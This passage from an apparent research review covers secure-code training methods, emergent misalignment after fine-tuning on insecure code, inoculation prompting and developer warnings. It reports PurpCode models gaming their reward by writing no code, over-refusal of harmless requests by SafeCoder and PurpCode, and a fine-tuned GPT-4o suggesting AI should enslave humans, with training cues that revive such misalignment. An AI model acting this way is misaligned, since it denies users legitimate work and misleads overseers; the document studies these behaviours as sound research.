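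Thang and colleagues also excluded weaknesses that need "repository-level, multi-file, or deployment-context analysis", such as insecure deserialization, the danger in PyYAML's old `load` function. GoodVibe's results therefore come from code whose flaws a judge can recognise in a single snippet, and are not evidence that the trained models would choose well between `SafeLoader` and `UnsafeLoader`, or between the two generators for a random ID.

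### ProSec also teaches when a protection is unnecessary

In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) noticed that a model trained only on repaired code may start adding the repairs everywhere. Their example is sanitising, which makes special characters in text harmless. A website has to sanitise what visitors type before showing it to others, or a visitor could insert a program that runs in other people's browsers. A program that prints the same text in a command window shouldn't sanitise it, because that could change what the user sees.

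ProSec trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. To create the pairs, another language model rewrites ordinary programming requests so that they are likely to lead to a particular weakness. The model being trained answers them, and a static analyser picks out the insecure programs. The model is then told what is wrong and repairs its code, which Xu and colleagues found models could often do even though they had made the mistake themselves.

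Each repaired program can appear in two kinds of pair:

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to involve a danger, such as showing visitors' text on a web page | The repaired program | The insecure program |
| The original, ordinary request | An ordinary program | The repaired program |

The same sanitising code can therefore be right in one pair and wrong in the other. This is unusually close to the problem of code whose safety depends on its use, but the model can learn when to sanitise only because the two requests differ. It can't learn a similar distinction from the request for a random ID, which doesn't show how the ID will be used.

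Xu and colleagues tested the method on two small models. The share of insecure programs fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. Both models also became slightly better at ordinary programming tasks.

The ordinary pairs were essential for preserving the model's programming ability. In a smaller test, the researchers used only a tenth of them. The trained model wrote insecure programs 5.9% of the time, but its score on ordinary tasks fell to 15.3%, from 42.8% before training. With 70% of the ordinary pairs, 25.6% of programs were insecure and the score was 45.1%. Comparing the two models on security alone would have favored the first, despite its much lower score on ordinary tasks.

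### PurpCode and the reward for refusing

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about security rules before answering. In the first stage, the models learned from worked examples. For a request to load a YAML file, the reasoning should mention the danger of unchecked input and recommend PyYAML's `safe_load` over `load`. The second stage used reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks, and a static analyser checked the code for security.

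At first the models learned to earn the full reward by writing no code, because a reply without code contains no insecure code. Liu and colleagues changed the rewards for security tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for insecure code. They kept a reward for refusals because the model should refuse some malicious requests, and because they considered a refusal better than a vulnerable program.

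The effect of the 0.8 depends on the model's other attempts at the same request, because the training compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a model makes four attempts at a task, and three produce secure code and one is a refusal, the average reward is 0.95 and the refusal has an advantage of about −1.7, so the model becomes less likely to refuse. If one attempt is secure, one is a refusal and two are insecure, the average is 0.45 and the refusal's advantage is about +0.8, so training encourages refusals, though less than it encourages secure code. A model that often fails at a harmless task could therefore learn to refuse it.

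To check for this, Liu and colleagues wrote XSCode, a set of 589 harmless programming requests that contain words associated with security. They also compared PurpCode with ProSec and with SafeCoder, an older method that trains on repairs to real programs. All three started from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

| Test | No extra training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
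| Secure programs (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Programs that were secure and worked (CWEval, Python) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Harmless requests answered with secure code (XSCode) | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary tasks solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder looks excellent on the first test, but the other tests show that it made this model refuse harmless requests and write programs that didn't work. PurpCode avoided both problems, but its gain was only four percentage points when the code also had to work.

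XSCode measures only one kind of over-caution, refusal. A model passes if it answers and the analyser finds no flaw, so a model that wrote a parser strict enough to reject the user's own settings file would pass.

PurpCode also takes some decisions away from the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a program that sends email and says not to consider security measures, and the model declines to write it. The user may be testing a mail server on a private computer, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would generally let an informed user choose to omit those measures.

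A later method, from *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), discourages useless answers more directly by penalising the model for "secure" code that is empty, much too short or structured very differently from what it wrote before training. This penalty protects the program's original behaviour, but the model can't learn from it whether that behaviour was safe for the user's purpose.

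Safer defaults can also depend on the wording of a request. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-tested SafeCoder and two other methods, and small changes to the prompts made all three less secure. Some programs passed the security check but could not run properly, including one that treated a web request as the wrong type of object.

### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to write insecure code and then looked at what else changed. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the idea came from research into whether models can describe their own behaviour. The research group Truthful AI had trained a model to prefer risky bets, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The model then called its approach "bold", although the training data never mentioned risk. The group next trained a model on insecure code.

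Betley and colleagues published the result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. A later version appeared in Nature on 14 January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

After this training, the model wrote insecure code 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. It also gave misaligned (hostile, deceptive or harmful) answers to 20% of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

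Two control datasets helped to find the cause. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe all three:

| Dataset | What the user asked for | What the assistant wrote | Broadly misaligned afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same insecure code | No |

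The secure dataset shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause this effect. The educational dataset is more informative, because its answers are identical to the insecure ones and only the requests differ. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model learns something about the character of the assistant in the examples. An assistant that gives people dangerous code without telling them appears malicious, but one that gives a teacher the flawed examples they asked for is being helpful.

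Other researchers have reproduced the main result, though not in every model. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on the insecure dataset made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the finding with GPT-4o but cites earlier work that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. Among the open models in that study, those that started out better aligned tended to worsen more, possibly because they were more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

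Measured rates of misalignment depend on the method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the result depends on the choice of judge and the cut-off for a bad answer, and that a model damaged by fine-tuning can be hard to distinguish from a misaligned one. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found lower rates after training on code than after training on bad advice. One likely reason is that models trained on code often answered ordinary questions with more code, which the judge didn't count as misaligned.

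### Stating a purpose during training

In the educational dataset, the user's request gave an innocent reason for the insecure code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed a more general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They train the model on examples with an added system prompt that calls for the unwanted behaviour, then remove that prompt when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried it on a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. They think the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

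GPT-4.1 was far less misaligned in unrelated conversations when its training on insecure code included the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". A prompt that described the assistant's code as often containing a subtle error also reduced misalignment. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code, but not the errors, did not, so the prompt has to describe the behaviour it is meant to suppress.

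The method did not make the code safer. Even without the prompt, the models kept writing the kind of insecure code they had learned from the training data. A model can therefore behave well in conversation and still write code that puts its users at risk, so good behaviour elsewhere is weak evidence that its code is safe.

Inoculation depends on how the model responds to the chosen prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, describes small experiments in which the method overshot or had the opposite of the intended effect. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models rejected harmful instructions. Earlier research found that prompts tend to work better when they produce the behaviour more strongly.

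### Cues that bring the misalignment back

Dubiński and colleagues found that several of these remedies left some misalignment in place. They asked the usual test questions again, but with wording that resembled the training data:

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3%, when told to format the answer as a Python string |
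| GPT-4o, with insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41%, with the same instruction |
| GPT-4.1, with the educational dataset | Near zero | 7.1%, when the user mentioned preparing a class |

The last row weakens the original conclusion about the educational dataset. Stating an educational purpose had prevented misalignment in ordinary conversations, but it also gave the model a cue. The misalignment rate was only 0.3% with GPT-4o, so the effect may depend on the model. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording.

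The second row also qualifies OpenAI's finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. A model can pass the ordinary test long before the misalignment has disappeared everywhere. Still, the 0.41% rate is small, and further training clearly helped.

Inoculated models had similar problems. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, innocent system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring out misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already seen misalignment return when a system prompt mentioned the security of the model's code.

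Companies usually train on a model's own answers, which may make inoculation more reliable. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to the test questions were misaligned after it trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also stopped similar or opposite prompts from causing any misalignment. The benefit varied, however, and training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't substantially reduce the problem.

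These cues matter for coding models because much of their work resembles the training data. A model that is misaligned only when it has to produce Python could seem normal in a general safety test and misbehave in a code editor. But the experiments used an artificial template and general questions, so the misalignment rates they found don't apply directly to everyday programming.

### Code that is harmful only in some programs

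Most of the code in the insecure dataset is unsafe in almost every use. No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on code that is harmless in most uses but dangerous in a few, such as functions that create IDs with a statistical random number generator.

Betley and colleagues' explanation gives some reason to expect a milder result from such code. Using `random.choice` for a label is normal and doesn't suggest that the assistant wants to hurt anyone. If the model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer, this code gives it little malice to learn from.

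But harmless examples can cause broad misalignment too. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned in unrelated conversations, while one trained on popular tastes did not. Researchers can't yet reliably predict from a dataset's content how far its effects will spread.

The experiments also don't imply that a model has bad intentions whenever it writes insecure code. GoodVibe and ProSec started with ordinary models that often wrote insecure code, and a short instruction or a description of the flaw was frequently enough to get a better program. The educational dataset put the purpose of the code in the user's request and left the assistant's answers unchanged, so it can't show what a model would learn from insecure code annotated with a warning.

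## Warnings and comments on risky code

If a model can't ask a question or find a version of the code that suits every use, it can still warn the user. If someone wants a lenient parser for old settings files, the model can write one and add a comment saying that the parser isn't safe for untrusted data. This helps only if the model notices the danger and someone acts on the warning.

### How often models warn without being asked

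In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether models point out dangers in code that a user pastes in. They used 300 Stack Overflow questions containing Python or JavaScript code that CodeQL had flagged as insecure. In each case, the programmer was asking about something else.

One programmer was downloading a list of web pages and asked why `%0A` appeared at the end of each address. The code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the check of a website's identity and lets someone on the network impersonate the site. All three models in the study explained the stray characters, but none mentioned that the check was off.

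For half of the questions, someone on Stack Overflow had pointed out the danger in a reply. The models had probably seen many of those replies in training. Nobody had done so for the other half, and the researchers disguised that code by renaming variables and restructuring loops without changing what it did. Three of them then read all 900 answers and counted the ones that warned about the flaw:

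| Model | Flaw already pointed out on Stack Overflow | Flaw not pointed out, code disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

Memory may not explain the whole difference between the columns, because the disguised questions also contained a wider variety of flaws.

The models warned most often about badly kept secrets, mentioning passwords and keys written directly into the code about 30% of the time. They almost never mentioned code that let a user choose which file the program opened. A password in the code is easy to recognise, but letting a user choose a file is dangerous mainly if that user is a stranger, and a short question rarely reveals who the users are.

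The study counts every missing warning as a failure, although some of the programs may have been safe where they ran. All 300 questions contained flagged code, so the results can't show how often the models would have warned about harmless code.

These models are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the count with the models of late 2026. According to the more recent *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), models can identify vulnerabilities in code they have written, but they give the code to the user without checking it. The newer agents that copied insecure code from their projects also found most of the flaws once the researchers asked them to look.

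### Asking for warnings

Sajadi and colleagues then chose 50 questions on which no model had given a warning, and put them to GPT-4 again with a short addition. The table gives the number of answers that dealt with the flaw:

| Addition to the question | Flaw already pointed out (25 questions) | Code disguised (25 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| "Address security vulnerabilities" | 19 | 6 |
| CodeQL's description of each flaw | 24 | 20 |

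Three words in the prompt were usually enough to get GPT-4 to point out the familiar flaws, so it could already recognise them. It usually missed the disguised flaws until the prompt described them. Missing the familiar flaws resembles a specification failure, and missing the disguised ones resembles a capability failure, except that the model lacked the ability to notice a flaw rather than to build a protection.

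With CodeQL's descriptions, GPT-4 dealt only with security in 4 of the 50 answers and ignored what the programmer had asked. One programmer wanted to stop a database from storing the same user several times, and got advice about handling login details instead.

A CodeQL description also includes the analyser's assumption about how the code will be used. If CodeQL has wrongly treated a chart label as a secret, the model will repeat the mistake in a confident explanation.

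### What the warnings contained

The researchers looked for three kinds of information in each warning: the cause of the flaw, how an attacker could exploit it, and a fix. The code in one question used JavaScript's `eval`, a function that runs any text as a program, on text from a web page's address. Claude 3 replied only that programmers should generally avoid `eval` because of security and speed. Llama 3 also suggested a safer way to store the values. GPT-4 did both and explained that someone could manipulate the text to run their own code.

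The models' warnings were more complete than those from people on Stack Overflow, many of whom left only a brief comment. The models gave the cause in 91% to 95% of their warnings, compared with 82% for people. Both models and people explained the exploit less often than the cause or the fix.

Explaining the exploit in a warning is especially useful when the model can't see how the user will run the code. Telling someone who is drawing a chart that `random` is insecure doesn't help them much. If the warning explains that a person who sees enough IDs can predict the next one, the user can work out that this doesn't matter for labels but would let an attacker guess a reset link. None of the study's three categories records whether a warning named the uses in which the code is dangerous, although users need that most when their program's safety depends on how it is used.

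General warnings are easier to write than specific ones, but less useful. Before their main experiment, Sajadi and colleagues examined 102 technical conversations from 2023 in which ChatGPT or the user mentioned security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69. The researchers classed 42 of its remarks as broad, such as a reminder to "always keep the user's privacy and security in mind", and 24 as specific.

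Users continued the discussion of security in only 14 of the 69 conversations. After ChatGPT reminded one user about attacks on database queries, the user asked it to rewrite the code in the safe form. The others didn't necessarily ignore the warning, since some may have fixed the code themselves. The conversations also may not be typical, because users had chosen to share them publicly.

### A warning in place of a fix

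One objection to annotation is that a model may describe a protection instead of building it. *Analyzing Vulnerabilities of Code Generated By LLMs*, a May 2026 poster from Washington State University by Richards-Perhatch, Milander and colleagues, reports this behavior. Four models each wrote web applications from four prompts, five times per prompt, and four models wrote C programs from six other prompts. In both sets, the answers often acknowledged security features that the code didn't have. The poster doesn't give a figure for how often.

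Whether such an acknowledgement is a failure depends on the feature. None of the 80 web applications used HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. On many websites, a separate server in front of the application handles the encryption, and the application's own code doesn't show whether that server exists, so a note that the site needs HTTPS is a reasonable reply.

A warning is a poor response when the model could have added the protection in a line or two. The applications were weakest against clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks visitors into pressing hidden buttons on a real page. A program can usually prevent this with one extra setting in its responses, so writing the warning would take the model about as much effort as fixing the problem. For the random ID, replacing `random.choice` takes less work than explaining why it may be dangerous.

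Some coding standards accept a comment in place of a fix if the use is harmless. The Java rules from CMU SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, allow the predictable `java.util.Random` in "noncritical applications operating on nonsensitive data", such as a game, provided that the programmer documents the exception. Their sample code does it like this:

```java
Random number = new Random(); // Used only for demo purposes
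```

This comment gives the programmer's reason for accepting the generator, so a reviewer can check whether that reason still applies. But it omits that the numbers are predictable, and a reader who copies the line into a real program might think that only the demonstration was temporary. The earlier comment on `random_id` would help that reader more because it named the dangerous uses.

### Whether developers act on a warning

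The best evidence that warnings can work comes from a controlled experiment by Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*. They modified PyCrypto, a Python library for encryption, so that it printed a warning whenever a program used a weak method. The warning contained:

- the file, the line number and the insecure code
- the danger, in words that don't require knowledge of cryptography
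- a secure replacement that the developer could copy
- a way to turn the warning off
- links to further reading

The researchers asked Python programmers to write two short functions, one that encrypts text and one that creates a key and stores it safely. They randomly assigned each programmer the ordinary library or the modified one. The invitation didn't mention security, but the instructions described an app for volunteers who collect sensitive information in dangerous places. Fifty-three people finished and gave usable results.

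Warnings appeared for 11 pieces of code, and developers then made 8 of them (73%) secure. In the group with the ordinary library, 22 pieces would have triggered a warning, and only one became secure. Everyone who was shown a warning noticed it. Of the three developers whose code stayed insecure, two ignored the warning and one tried to turn it off.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but 73% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 11 cases. The participants were also unusually willing, since they were unpaid and the researchers had emailed 38,533 invitations. Also, only half of the 22 insecure solutions in the group with the modified library triggered a warning.

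Even at this success rate, warnings would protect fewer people than using a cryptographic generator for the random ID by default. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, 50 people were building reset links. If 73% of them acted on a warning, about 14 would still have predictable links, whereas the cryptographic generator would protect all 50.

Gorski and colleagues argue that their warnings can't be false alarms, because a weak encryption method is weak even if the developer chose it to work with an old system. That is true of encryption, but the modified library also warned about MD5, an old method for fingerprinting files. MD5 is unsafe for passwords and signatures but works well in a program that finds duplicate photos on its owner's disk. The library has no more information about what MD5 is being used for than a model has about what the random ID is for.

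Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested warnings about an AI assistant's advice. They asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores passwords, and gave most of them a ChatGPT-like assistant manipulated to suggest MD5. Of those warned that the assistant's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted weak code. Those developers mistakenly thought the code was secure, and many were confident about it.

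That is close to the 3 in 11 who left their code insecure in the PyCrypto experiment, although the tasks and warnings differed. Most developers in both studies responded well.

Neither experiment shows whether people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. Gorski and colleagues tested only a first encounter and left this effect, called habituation, to later work. PyYAML gives a reason for concern, since many programs broke at version 6.0 after two and a half years of warnings. Go's warnings about `rand.Read` were more effective and led to the discovery of some predictable keys.

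### Developers who think their code is secure

A warning leaves the decision to the developer, who may misjudge the danger. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), 47 people, most of them students, solved five security-related programming tasks. The researchers gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, and the other 14 worked without one. All could search the internet.

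Participants with the assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of the five tasks and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. All participants had heard at the start that the problems were related to security, so a general reminder did not prevent this overconfidence.

The study also had a sixth task, in which participants had to write a JavaScript function that displays text from a user "in the window of the browser". Perry and colleagues wanted to see whether people would sanitise the text, but many participants showed it in a pop-up message or printed it to the developer's console, where sanitising isn't necessary. The researchers decided that the question was too vague and left it out of the analysis. None of the participants who used the assistant to add the text to the page sanitised it.

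Codex was far weaker than today's models, so the amount of insecure code in the study is weak evidence about current assistants. But the overconfidence still appeared in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), which compared the work of 44 professional developers with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on harder tasks, but none of them produced a fully secure program with or without it. Many didn't realise this, although the researchers had said in advance that they would evaluate security.

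Doubting an AI assistant doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, studied how 21 students and 80 freelance developers store passwords. Participants worried that AI tools might give them outdated or vulnerable code, but often copied it anyway. Explicitly telling the freelancers to store the passwords securely made their programs significantly more secure, and this worked just as well when they were also told to use an AI tool.

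That instruction set a requirement before anyone had written the code. An annotation comes after the code works, so to act on it the developer must choose to reopen a finished task. The PyCrypto warnings also came after the code worked, but they supplied the replacement and appeared as soon as the developer ran the code.

### Comments that admit a risk

A comment stays with the code, where later developers and coding agents can read it, while a warning in a chat disappears from view when the user closes the window. Programmers have long left such notes for each other. Researchers call them self-admitted technical debt, where "technical debt" means shortcuts that somebody will have to repair later.

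Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, looked for these notes in code that developers had written with AI. They collected 6,540 different comments that mentioned an AI tool from public Python and JavaScript projects on GitHub. Only 81 also admitted that something was wrong or unfinished. In 17 of these (21%), the developer had put off testing the code. The figure was about 2% in an earlier study of ordinary comments, although 81 comments are too few for a firm comparison.

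Several developers had used code they didn't understand. One wrote beside a function from Copilot, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". A regex is a pattern for matching text, and programs often use one to check what users type. If this one checked input on a public website, the developer didn't know what input it would accept.

The search covered only comments with one of four standard markers, such as `TODO` or `FIXME`. It would have missed "not for production" or "never use for passwords", which are closer to what a model might write. No published study seems to have checked whether anyone later removed the risks that such comments describe in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks flaws from AI assistants over time, but not the comments about them. In one of its cases, a developer later removed `shell=True`, a setting that can let an attacker add commands, and described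 the change as a security improvement.

Older research on comments written by people suggests that a missing comment is weak evidence that someone fixed the problem. *Wait For It* (2019) found that when developers removed a comment admitting a problem, they often deleted the surrounding code too. Deleting the code also removes the danger, but developers may have done it only because the program no longer needed that code.

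Developers seldom record security problems in code comments. Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues (2024), in *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, examined 8,812 admissions of technical debt in open-source projects and found 201 that pointed to a security weakness. Of those, 29 were among the 4,071 code comments and 123 were among the 3,276 passages from issue reports. Developers can overlook a comment for years, even though an issue report would stay on the project's list until somebody closed it.

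The researchers also surveyed 222 developers about this practice. Many said they leave such notes to help colleagues find weak code or to encourage attention to security. They also saw a risk that the notes would help attackers.

This objection is strongest for a comment that describes a flaw in a running system, such as a login check that doesn't work. It is much weaker for a comment on where a function may be used. An attacker learns nothing about a chart program from "Never use for passwords". If someone has used the function for passwords anyway, and the project is open source, the attacker could also learn that from the code.

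### Why Sonar is giving up security hotspots

SonarQube's security hotspots, such as the use of a weak random number generator, resemble annotation, except that a developer has to respond to them. According to Sonar, the developer first reads about the risk, then answers questions under the heading "Ask Yourself Whether", and then looks at the recommended fixes. The hotspot stays on the list as "To review" until somebody marks it as one of the following:

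| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The risk is real, and a fix is still to come |
| Fixed | The developer has changed the code |
| Safe | The code needs no change, for example because another protection covers it |

Hotspots have two features that ordinary code comments lack. A reviewer can add comments to a hotspot, so the next person can see who judged the generator harmless and why. A company can also refuse to release a program until somebody has reviewed its hotspots.

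Sonar separated Security Hotspots from vulnerabilities to keep developers' trust. Ann explained in *Blog post: Security Hotspots maintain engagement in developer-led security* that when the analyser reports a vulnerability, developers have to know there is something to fix. A hotspot has about a 50% chance of being a real problem, so listing the two together would make developers trust the whole list less. For weak random number generators, CodeQL instead tries to determine whether the generated value is sensitive.

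Sonar nevertheless decided to drop hotspots in 2026. Alex reported in *Moving Security Hotspots to Security Issues* that most users had not understood how a hotspot differed from an ordinary finding. Many never opened the tab that listed hotspots, and users assumed hotspots were less important because they were listed separately. The objection that nobody reads warnings was therefore partly true even of a system designed to make people respond to them.

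The company's solution is to report all of these findings as security issues. Alex expects some projects to fail their automatic quality checks as a result, and calls this a benefit because it will make them more secure. That is true when the code is dangerous, but when it is harmless, the developer has to change it anyway or dismiss the alarm, and each false alarm makes the next one easier to dismiss. Developers at the company behind Semgrep fixed none of the seven weak generators that a similar rule had flagged.

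Sonar had received no complaints after moving its rules about secrets in code, but those rules are an easy case because a password written into a program is usually a mistake, while a weak random number generator often isn't.

A coding model that warns about everything would lose its users' trust in the same way, and Anthropic already considers needless caveats a fault. But unlike SonarQube, which uses the same text for every weak random number generator, a model can refer to the user's own program in the warning, and can omit the warning if the request makes clear that the value is a label.

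### How researchers score warnings, and what training rewards

Sajadi and colleagues scored warnings by what they contained, while Gorski and colleagues measured whether people changed their code. A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, since a complete explanation doesn't help a user who doesn't read it. When the model can't see how the code will be used, a good warning should also affect people differently. The developer of the reset link should change the generator, and the person drawing a chart should carry on. No published study seems to have measured both effects.

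Like CIPHER, most security benchmarks give a model no credit for a warning, because comments don't affect a test that attacks the running program.

The same is true of the training methods that reward secure code. PurpCode gives insecure code a reward of 0, whatever the model writes beside it, and ProSec trains on pairs of answers that differ in the code. Sajadi and colleagues suggest that better training data or further fine-tuning might make models more attentive to security in their explanations, but they didn't train a model. There seems to be no published method for training a coding model to annotate code whose safety depends on its use.

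Simply rewarding a model for each warning would probably cause a new problem, because the model could earn points by warning about every function it wrote. Similarly, PurpCode's models at first earned full marks by writing no code at all.
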